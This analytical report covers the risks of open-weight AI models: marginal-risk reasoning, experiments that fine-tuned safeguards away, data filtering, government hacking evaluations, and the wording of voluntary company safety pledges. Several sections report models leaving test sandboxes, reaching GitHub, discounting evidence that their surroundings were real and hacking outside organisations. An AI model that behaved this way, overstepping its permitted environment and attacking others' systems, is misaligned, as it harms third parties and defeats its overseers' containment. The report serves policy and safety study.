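As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 unskilled people each attempt the same harmful task, and 30 succeed with the help of a new open-weight model whose safeguards they have removed. The marginal risk depends on how many would have succeeded without that model.

| What people could already use | Successes before the release | Successes after it | Added by the release |
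|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Web search and a slightly weaker open model | 27 | 30 | 3 |
| Web search and a stronger closed model that nearly always refuses | 12 | 30 | 18 |

The new model is the same in every row. In the third row, the closed model is more capable, but few people can get it to help. An analyst who compared only the two models' abilities would conclude that the release added no risk. That conclusion would be about right if the closed model's safeguards were easy to evade.

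Now suppose that five open models come out one after another, and each adds four successes. The total rises from 10 to 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds only four to what people could already do, because the baseline includes the earlier releases, but together the five models have tripled the total. If a government had decided that 25 was intolerable, the fourth release would have crossed that line even though it added no more than the others.

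### OpenAI's worst-case test

Researchers usually assess misuse in three ways, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*: automated tests, attempts by experts to elicit harmful help, and trials that compare people with and without access to a model. Automated tests are easy to repeat but capture little of the trial and error in a real attack. Few of these assessments measure marginal risk. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not systematically compare open models with existing alternatives.

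OpenAI made such a comparison before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Other developers had typically reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that those figures describe the model as released, but a determined attacker would alter it first. They therefore took the role of an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch.

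The team produced a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. It also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. It compared them mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

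The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored below it on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four other tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. In cybersecurity, extra training made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed a simulated attack on a network without hints.

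OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results in deciding to release the models. An internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, a kind of comparison also used in Meta's safety policy. On most of the tests, another open model already scored about as well.

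The study may have overstated the marginal risk in some ways and understated it in others. The team did not retrain the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. But its training data was limited and its software tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack. And o3 was no longer the top of the closed range, because OpenAI had begun treating another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

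Wallace and colleagues considered the added risk small, but they warned against relying on marginal risk alone, for the reason the five invented releases illustrate. They also expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace. Their study supports the release of gpt-oss in August 2025 much better than it supports a general policy of releasing any model that resembles the last one.

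### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Trained refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it was trained not to share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could prevent a model from acquiring that knowledge. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on the full collection of text and others on a filtered version.

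The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version discarded all of them, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which checked whether they were dangerous. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

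The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and no better than chance on one form of the test. Their scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably. Up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining largely failed to restore the missing knowledge, although a few hundred steps are usually enough to defeat safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either.

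This is the best evidence so far against the premise that a released model's safeguards can never last, but it is a limited exception. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, and none of the defences tested withstood a combination of attacks. The models were also small and weaker than others of their size, and the researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions, not laboratory work. They concede that 10,000 steps is not many. An attacker's main difficulty might be finding good material to retrain the model on, since the research collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

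OpenAI's experience suggests that mild filtering may achieve nothing. The company cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, but the model still did as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Filtering also seems poorly suited to cybersecurity. A developer can sell a useful model that knows little about pathogens, but the skills for finding and exploiting software flaws overlap heavily with ordinary programming, which many customers pay for.

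### Government tests of Chinese models

Two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, have tested the leading Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In the announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The evaluation mainly helps customers choose between products. Its finding that DeepSeek's models are less secure for their users does not establish what an attacker would gain from them.

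Models tested later were stronger. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, and the following spring it said the same of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It then examined Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. The model's safeguards let it help develop software exploits, which turn a flaw into an attack, and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. The model appeared more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI noted that this gives little protection once people run the model themselves.

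*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports UK AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On one long attack, it got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before it. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests, though DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks, but not persistently.

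Price matters as well as skill, because attackers can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the long attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model was also less capable on that test, so these prices are not for equal performance. UK AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its results probably slightly understate what those models can do.

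### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes. The British and American institutes tested it before anyone could download it and published their results on 23 July.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any other open model the two bodies had tested, but well behind the best closed models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of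 20 flaws.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. The institutes ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

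Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes switched off the outer protections on the closed models in the comparison to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the protections on. The scores therefore show that Kimi K3 was less capable than the best closed models, but not that it added less to what an ordinary attacker could do. Whether it did depends on how often the closed models' protections hold, as in the third row of the invented example.

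Tests give mixed evidence on how much risk open weights add. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. But another non-profit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The protection closed models offer evidently varies a great deal between developers.

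In August the US security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had got out of an AISI sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) quotes the company's founder, Yaron Singer, as saying that the lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model". The model had not tried to break into anyone else's systems. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports a dispute over how much of the blame lay with the model and how much with the sandbox's configuration. Leaving through a gap in a badly configured sandbox takes less skill than breaking out of a sound one, so the episode adds little to the institutes' measurements.

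### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models follow closed ones after a predictable delay, defenders can anticipate what open models will be able to do. AISI describes the delay as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Estimates of the delay vary by subject and method.

*Open-weight models*, a collection of analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives separate figures for general ability and hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The most recent figure is in UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026.

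| Source | Date of estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | Spring 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
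| UK AISI | December 2026 | Hacking | Broadly unchanged since July |

These figures do not form a single trend, because CAISI measured how far one Chinese model trailed the leading American models, while Epoch averaged the gap over several months. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap, which was almost twice as large on private ones. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

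All the estimates are compatible with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which put the gap between open and closed models at less than a year. Four to seven months is a reasonable summary for hacking, but averages can hide sudden changes. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and in July AISI could not tell whether open models would repeat them.

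Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. Neither model completed UK AISI's hardest network, and Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. UK AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held, while the ability available to everyone had risen. The risk can therefore grow even if the gap stays the same. By November, anyone could download a model roughly as capable as one that only Anthropic's customers had been able to use in June, and could run it without Anthropic's protections.

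### When closed models attacked outside systems

In the summer of 2026, the closed developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each reported accidents in which their models left test environments and hacked the systems of outside organisations. Hugging Face was one of the victims, according to The Straits Times.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four of the company's own cases. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The UK government's AISI also disclosed that, during one of its routine hacking tests, AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

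These incidents are strong evidence against the idea that keeping a model's weights private keeps the model under control. The companies had the weights, the staff and the monitoring, and their models still broke into other people's computers. Outsiders also had to rely largely on the companies to explain what had gone wrong. The incidents of summer 2026 are better examples for the signatories of Mozilla's joint statement than any they had in 2023.

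The incidents do not show that open release would have been safer. Developers of open-weight models also test them before release and can make the same sandboxing mistakes, as the Kimi K3 episode suggests. The incidents also do not settle the question of recall, because a closed developer can still retrain a reckless model and block access to it in the meantime, while no developer can do this to copies that people have already downloaded.

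Better sandboxes would address closed developers' failures to contain models they still controlled. They would not address the concern of critics of open release, who feared what other people would do with models that nobody controlled.

### The claims of 2023, three years on

The critics at Bletchley were right that released weights cannot be recalled. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in 2025 and quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, agreed that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". In the same passage, it credited open weights with helping researchers around the world to improve models and correct their flaws. OpenAI's experiment confirmed the critics' warning about safeguards, and filtering is so far only a partial exception.

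The critics of open release were less accurate about timing. Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks. Almost two years later, OpenAI tried and failed to get gpt-oss to reach the company's High level. So far, the evidence on timing favors those who defended the release of Llama 2 and its immediate successors. But Clegg's and LeCun's descriptions of weak models no longer fit the ones people can download, such as Kimi K3.

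The finding by Kapoor and colleagues that open models added little risk in the search for software flaws is also dated. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a test of GLM-5.3, then the strongest open model at hacking, on Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before the repaired browser reaches users. For six releases, the model turned those fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had already found the flaws and written the repairs, so better detection would not have prevented the attacks.

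Defenders of openness were right that open models help people protect themselves. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence when OpenAI's model broke into the company. In The Next Web's report, Delangue argued that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face is an AI company with specialists on its staff, so its experience is a poor guide to how a hospital would cope.

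Biology, which worried the critics most in 2023, remains the hardest subject to judge. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a trial with 20 people that compared Beam's help on biology tasks with Kimi K3's and found no statistically significant difference. A trial that small would probably detect only a large difference. Critics might also object to the baseline, because they might think Moonshot should never have released Kimi K3.

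## How company pledges were worded so that open-weight developers could sign

On 21 July 2023, three days after Meta published Llama 2, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Only Meta was giving away the weights of its leading language models. It could sign without changing that practice because the commitment on security covers only weights that a company has not released. The same wording reappeared in Meta's answers to the British government that October and in the Seoul commitments the following May.

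### The White House wording

The third commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to invest in safeguards against hackers and disloyal insiders "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The explanation underneath mentions only unreleased weights, which settles a slight ambiguity in the phrase. It could otherwise have covered published weights that were still proprietary, as Llama 2's arguably were because Meta kept its own licence terms on them. Companies are to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely enough to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", which does not include a company's decision to publish its own weights.

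An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), comes closer to a rule about open release. According to the fact sheet, the companies agree that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". A company therefore has to consider the risks, but no level of risk obliges it to keep the weights private.

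The commitments also had a narrow scope. Those that refer to particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. Llama 2, Meta's main open-weight model, was weaker than GPT-4, so it was not covered.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, counted open release among the most notable omissions. The companies had not explained how they would decide whether to publish weights, or how safety test results would affect a decision to release a model in any form. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised, because the seven companies disagreed about openness. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection, had warned publicly against what he called "naive open source". He said in 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* that he had taken "a lot of heat" for this and had meant future models, which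 could give small groups powers like those of a state. A pledge that endorsed or restricted open release would probably have lost at least one signatory.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, the developer of the open image generator Stable Diffusion. The text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the commitment on weights word for word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House did change the scope, so that the commitments applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Under the July definition, a company well behind OpenAI could have signed and had no model in scope for years.

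### Meta's answers to the British government

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. It published seven companies' answers on 27 October 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the areas:

1. responsible capability scaling, meaning plans for managing risk as models become more capable
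2. evaluations and red teaming
3. reporting and sharing information about models
4. security controls, including securing model weights
5. a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
6. identifiers of AI-generated material
7. research on the risks of AI
8. preventing and monitoring misuse
9. controls and audits of training data

Areas two to seven came from the White House commitments. The British government added the other three, and two of those, capability scaling and misuse, were awkward for a company that published weights.

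The government's guide to good practice, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), dealt with open release directly. It classed open-sourcing as "irreversible deployment" and advised companies to release a model in small or reversible ways first. It also advised them to acknowledge that some models might carry extra risk if made open, even after attempts to make them safe, but added that the benefits to researchers might sometimes outweigh that risk. Its advice on misuse was mainly for models offered through an API, and it noted that many of the methods were unavailable to open-source developers, who could still try to enforce their licences. The government presented the guide as a set of options for companies, not as policy.

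Meta (2023) answered the question about capability scaling mostly by describing work it had already done. It offered Llama 2 as evidence that a company could release open-source products with safety in mind, and it cited the White House commitments as a reasonable balance between present and future risks. It did not name a level of risk at which it would withhold a model. On evaluations, it reported testing whether its models could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It wrote that the findings were "marginal" and that it had mitigated them.

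Meta's main argument for openness, made in its answer about vulnerabilities, was that thousands of outside contributors could find risks faster than the company could alone. It also said that "not every model or technology" was suitable for an open-source licence. The answer listed ways to report problems with Llama 2: a page for faults in the model, a form for risky outputs, a channel for security bugs and an email address for breaches of the licence.

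Meta's entire answer on monitoring misuse after deployment was "See response above". On a charitable reading, this refers to the reporting channels in the previous answer, and Meta had little else to offer for Llama 2. But those channels depend on someone reporting the misuse, and a person who runs a downloaded model at home to plan a crime will not report it. Meta could have given a more informative answer by explaining that it had no way to see such use.

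The government's heading on security referred to "securing model weights" without limiting this to unreleased ones. Meta added that limit by quoting the third White House commitment, promising to protect its *unreleased* weights for frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments". The promise therefore excluded any model Meta had published and any unpublished model too weak to meet the White House definition.

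Two outside reviews of the companies' answers ranked Meta last. For *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had 15 researchers compare six companies' answers with the 42 practices in the guide. Anthropic scored 82 per cent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48. Meta lost points mainly on securing weights and on misuse, which the reviewers connected with its stance on open source. The other review, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One of its reviewers, Matthew Gray, summed up Meta's position as "Believes in open source; fighting the brief at several points."

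These scores partly reflect the choice of standards, since no developer can fully meet API-based standards for a model it has given away. They also don't show that the closed companies were well prepared. The closed developers' main advantage in the argument was their power to withdraw a model, but in October 2023 none of the six companies had satisfied the reviewers that it was prepared to roll back or withdraw one quickly in response to severe misuse.

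### The safety-testing statement

On the summit's second day, the UK government published *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement that names ten companies, including Meta and Mistral alongside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies and the governments present recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models.

Under the statement, developers and governments should test frontier models before and after deployment, and the governments' tests should focus on dangers such as threats to national security. Developers are responsible for their own safety tests and for technical measures to reduce risks. Companies that deploy the models and people who use them are also responsible for safe use, which is close to the division of responsibility that Mensch was defending that autumn. The statement does not mention weights, open source or APIs, and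 "deployed" can describe either a chatbot on a company's servers or a file that anyone can download.

Testing before deployment matters more for an open-weight developer than for a closed one, because it is the last chance to keep a dangerous model private. After deployment, a government institute can test an open-weight model more easily, since it can download the model without asking anyone, but a bad result is harder to act on because the developer cannot withdraw the model. The statement does not require companies to keep the ability to withdraw a model, so Meta and Mistral could accept it as readily as the others.

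Companies were slow to carry out the part of the pledges that applied equally to everyone. Four major developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their systems before deployment. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so.

### The Seoul commitments and an imagined release

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a longer text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It has three main parts: a promise to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France; a list of current best practices that the companies affirm; and eight numbered paragraphs on managing risk.

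The best practices repeat the eight White House commitments in shortened form and in the same order, so they keep the phrase "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The numbered paragraphs are newer, and the third includes "robust security controls for unreleased model weights", without the word "proprietary".

To see how the paragraphs apply to open weights, suppose a signatory finishes training a frontier model in March and publishes the weights in June. In September, outside researchers find that a cheaply fine-tuned version gives novices real help in making a dangerous pathogen.

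| Paragraph | The company's promise | From March to June | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout the model's life, including foreseeable misuse | Applies in full, and users' removal of safeguards is foreseeable | The company can keep testing but cannot see most use |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether the model has crossed them | Applies in full, with thresholds of the company's choosing | The company can still check |
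| III | Explain how it will reduce risks, for example by changing the model's behaviour and securing unreleased weights | The company must guard against theft and leaks | It has no secret weights left to guard, and users can reverse changes in behaviour |
| IV | Continue developing and deploying only if the remaining risk is below the thresholds | The company can withhold the model | It can withhold only later models |
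| V | Keep improving its methods and identify further protections as needed | Applies in full | The company can devise protections but cannot install them on other people's copies |
| VI | Assign responsibility and resources for all this | Applies in full | No change |
| VII | Tell the public how it is keeping its promises, except where that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information | Applies in full | No change |
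| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, "if at all" | Applies in full | No change |

In Paragraph IV, the strictest, companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below their thresholds. If the company's own testers had discovered the pathogen problem in April, it could not have justified publishing the weights by pointing to trained refusals, because Paragraph I requires it to consider how well its protections work against foreseeable misuse. It might still have offered the model through a filtered service. Meta and Mistral thus accepted in principle that some weights should never be published, a point on which Mozilla's joint statement took no position.

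By September, the paragraph has little effect on this model because people already have copies. The company has not clearly broken its promise if it assessed the model honestly in June. Paragraph V comes closest to a continuing duty, since it refers to additional protections "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". But it requires only a process for *identifying* those protections, so an open-weight developer can comply by identifying protections that it can no longer apply to the copies people have.

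### How much the text leaves to each company

The companies choose their own thresholds. They should take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", explain their choice, and give examples of intolerable situations. According to a note at the end, thresholds can depend on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, "deployment contexts" or other factors. The only firm condition is that people should be able to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

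Two companies with the same model could therefore reach opposite decisions and both comply. One might set its threshold at meaningful help for novices in making a pathogen and test a version with the safeguards removed. If the model gave that help, the company would have to keep the weights private. The other might set its threshold at a substantial increase over what existing open models already allow, so it could release the weights if a rival had just published something nearly as dangerous. Research on marginal risk calls this choice of comparison the baseline problem, and the Seoul text lets each company choose its own baseline.

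The text's reference to "deployment contexts" allows a company to set either a stricter or a looser threshold for published weights than for a service it monitors. A company could choose a stricter one because it could not intervene after release, which would fit the British guide's advice about irreversible deployment. It could also argue, as Mensch had about applications, that the risk arises where somebody else puts the model to use, and choose a looser one.

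The definition of frontier AI leaves a wider gap because it excludes models less capable than the most advanced ones. A company that publishes only its second-best model could argue that the commitments never apply to its open releases, even if one of those releases is more dangerous than any model that existed when the company signed.

Companies may also revise their approach later, provided that they publish their reasons. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties.

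### Who signed

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original 16 companies on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). For each company, the table names a language model whose weights the company had published by the time it signed. A dash means the company kept the weights of its main language models private.

| Company | Signed | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | 2025 | Yi |
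| Amazon | 2024 | – |
| Anthropic | 2024 | – |
| Cohere | 2024 | Command R |
| G42 | 2024 | Jais |
| Google | 2024 | Gemma |
| IBM | 2024 | Granite |
| Inflection AI | 2024 | – |
| Magic | 2025 | – |
| Meta | 2024 | Llama 3 |
| Microsoft | 2024 | Phi-3 |
| MiniMax | 2025 | MiniMax-01 |
| Mistral AI | 2024 | Mixtral |
| Naver | 2024 | – |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Nemotron |
| OpenAI | 2024 | – (gpt-oss followed in August 2025) |
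| Samsung Electronics | 2024 | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | 2024 | Falcon |
| xAI | 2024 | Grok-1 |
| Zhipu.ai (now Z.AI) | 2024 | ChatGLM |

Thirteen of the 20 signatories had published model weights, including ten of the first 16, so open release was common at Seoul, though for some companies it was a sideline. Google's open Gemma models were much smaller than its closed Gemini models, and even Mistral was keeping its largest model private in May 2024.

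Hugging Face did not sign. The commitments are for organisations that develop frontier models, and they give no role to hosting sites, although these sites can take down a model that proves dangerous. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which later released some of the strongest open-weight models, did not sign either.

### Whether the dispute over openness shaped the wording

Companies helped write the pledges. Meta told the British government that the White House commitments were "built with input from leading AI companies across industry". In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said that companies had "established" the Seoul commitments in collaboration with the two governments. The drafters may have written "unreleased" to bring Meta and Mistral in, but these statements don't establish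 that.

That press release also shows that open-weight developers saw no conflict between signing the pledge and releasing their models openly. Nick Clegg used his statement to promote Llama 3 and called wide access to AI essential. Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, said the institute was "committed to open source its large language models". The British government published both remarks in its announcement of the pledge, so it evidently accepted that signing and open release were compatible. But neither Clegg nor Aaraj said that their organisation had asked for particular wording, and the release contains no statement from Mistral.

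Some evidence of lobbying at the time comes from an interested source, Andrew Ng, who had suspected before Bletchley that large companies wanted to suppress open competition and who spoke at a forum in Seoul that week. His newsletter's *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reported that some large companies were still lobbying for safety measures that would hamper open-source developers, but it named no company or proposed clause. If anyone asked for limits on open release in the Seoul commitments, they failed, but that does not show who opposed them.

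A simpler explanation for the phrase is that White House officials were worried about theft. The third commitment is about hackers and insiders, and it compares weights with trade secrets. Ee and O'Brien note that senior American officials had warned that China might try to steal leading companies' models. Nobody can steal weights that their owner has put online for free, so a clause against theft would naturally cover only unreleased weights, even if no one involved had cared about open source. The wording also predates Bletchley by more than three months, so it cannot have come from the summit's framing or the letter that Mozilla organised against it.

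The best evidence that open-weight developers influenced the wording comes from comparing the Seoul text with the British guide of October 2023. The Seoul text has counterparts to the guide's thresholds, planned protections and preparations to pause, but not to its warning about irreversible release or its advice to try reversible forms first. One would expect these omissions if open-weight developers had objected.

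However, the Seoul text also lacks many practices suggested in the guide that would have burdened closed companies, such as checking the identity of API customers, preparing to withdraw a model rapidly and informing governments whenever a model reached a risk threshold. The Seoul commitments condense a guide of more than 40 pages into about a page and a half, and the drafters seem to have dropped most of the specific advice, including the advice on open release.

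Broad voluntary pledges also tend to be loose whatever their subject. Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments were often vague and used the same text for companies in very different businesses. Some companies had promised to secure model weights although they largely did not develop models. When the researchers scored 16 signatories on public evidence that they had kept their promises, securing weights had the lowest average of any commitment, at 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta but also Adobe and Palantir. The scores measure disclosure, and companies have good reasons not to publish security details, so some may have done more than the researchers could see. The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), another company text from the AI Seoul Summit, is vaguer still. In its opening, technology companies acknowledge their responsibilities and affirm the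 values of safety, innovation and inclusivity.

Only one change in these texts, to their scope, looks like an adjustment for particular signatories. When companies whose models trailed the frontier joined the White House commitments in September 2023, the definition of a covered model changed to include those models. The clause on weights stayed the same, even though Stability AI, whose business depended on open models, was joining. The clause already suited open developers, so it needed no amendment.

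Earlier drafts could settle the matter, for instance if one contained a duty to keep models recallable and a later one did not, but governments often hold these discussions in private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (August 2026) cited a source who said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed a new American framework, and smaller and open-source developers worried about its effect on the market. Without earlier drafts, the most likely explanation is that "unreleased" began as part of a clause against theft and survived because companies had already agreed to it. The word also spared the Seoul drafters an argument about open release. That may have been a reason to keep it, but no statement from a drafter or signatory confirms this.

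## What the open-weight signatories did after signing

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, which was the easiest of the commitments to check. Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit. It was the first document in which Meta, the largest defender of open release, set out when it would keep a model private. Several other companies that release model weights missed the deadline.

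### Which risks Meta counted

Most companies set their thresholds by what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, describes these thresholds as points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new protections. Meta instead based its thresholds on the disasters it wanted to prevent. It argued that the same ability can serve good and bad ends, so a threshold based on ability alone would overstate the danger and hold back harmless models. It also expected its list of disasters to stay valid longer than a list of abilities.

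The 2025 framework names six such outcomes. Three involve computers: a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network, automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud that causes widespread economic damage. The other three involve weapons: people with little or moderate skill obtaining known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact, skilled groups obtaining more destructive biological weapons, and skilled groups developing new ones. For each outcome, Meta wrote "threat scenarios", which describe part of what an attacker would have to do. In one, a small group without much training consistently carries out complex laboratory procedures.

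A risk had to meet four criteria to be included:

1. *Plausible.* Meta can trace a path from the model to the disaster and simulate part of it in a test.
2. *Catastrophic.* The harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
3. *Net new.* Nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described with existing tools and resources. The description includes the scale, the type of attacker and the cost.
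4. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* The damage is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

The third criterion covers automated versions of an existing crime, the "pig butchering" scam, in which criminals befriend victims over weeks before taking their money. Meta included them because a model might run these scams for much less than such services cost on the black market.

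Meta chose the criteria because it wanted a framework that it could apply and that would base decisions on evidence. As a result, the framework leaves out dangers that nobody can yet simulate and harms that build up gradually, however serious they might become.

### The three levels

Meta assigned each frontier model to one of three levels.

| Level | What Meta finds | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
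| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce that risk for the planned form of release | Stops development and limits access to a small number of experts |
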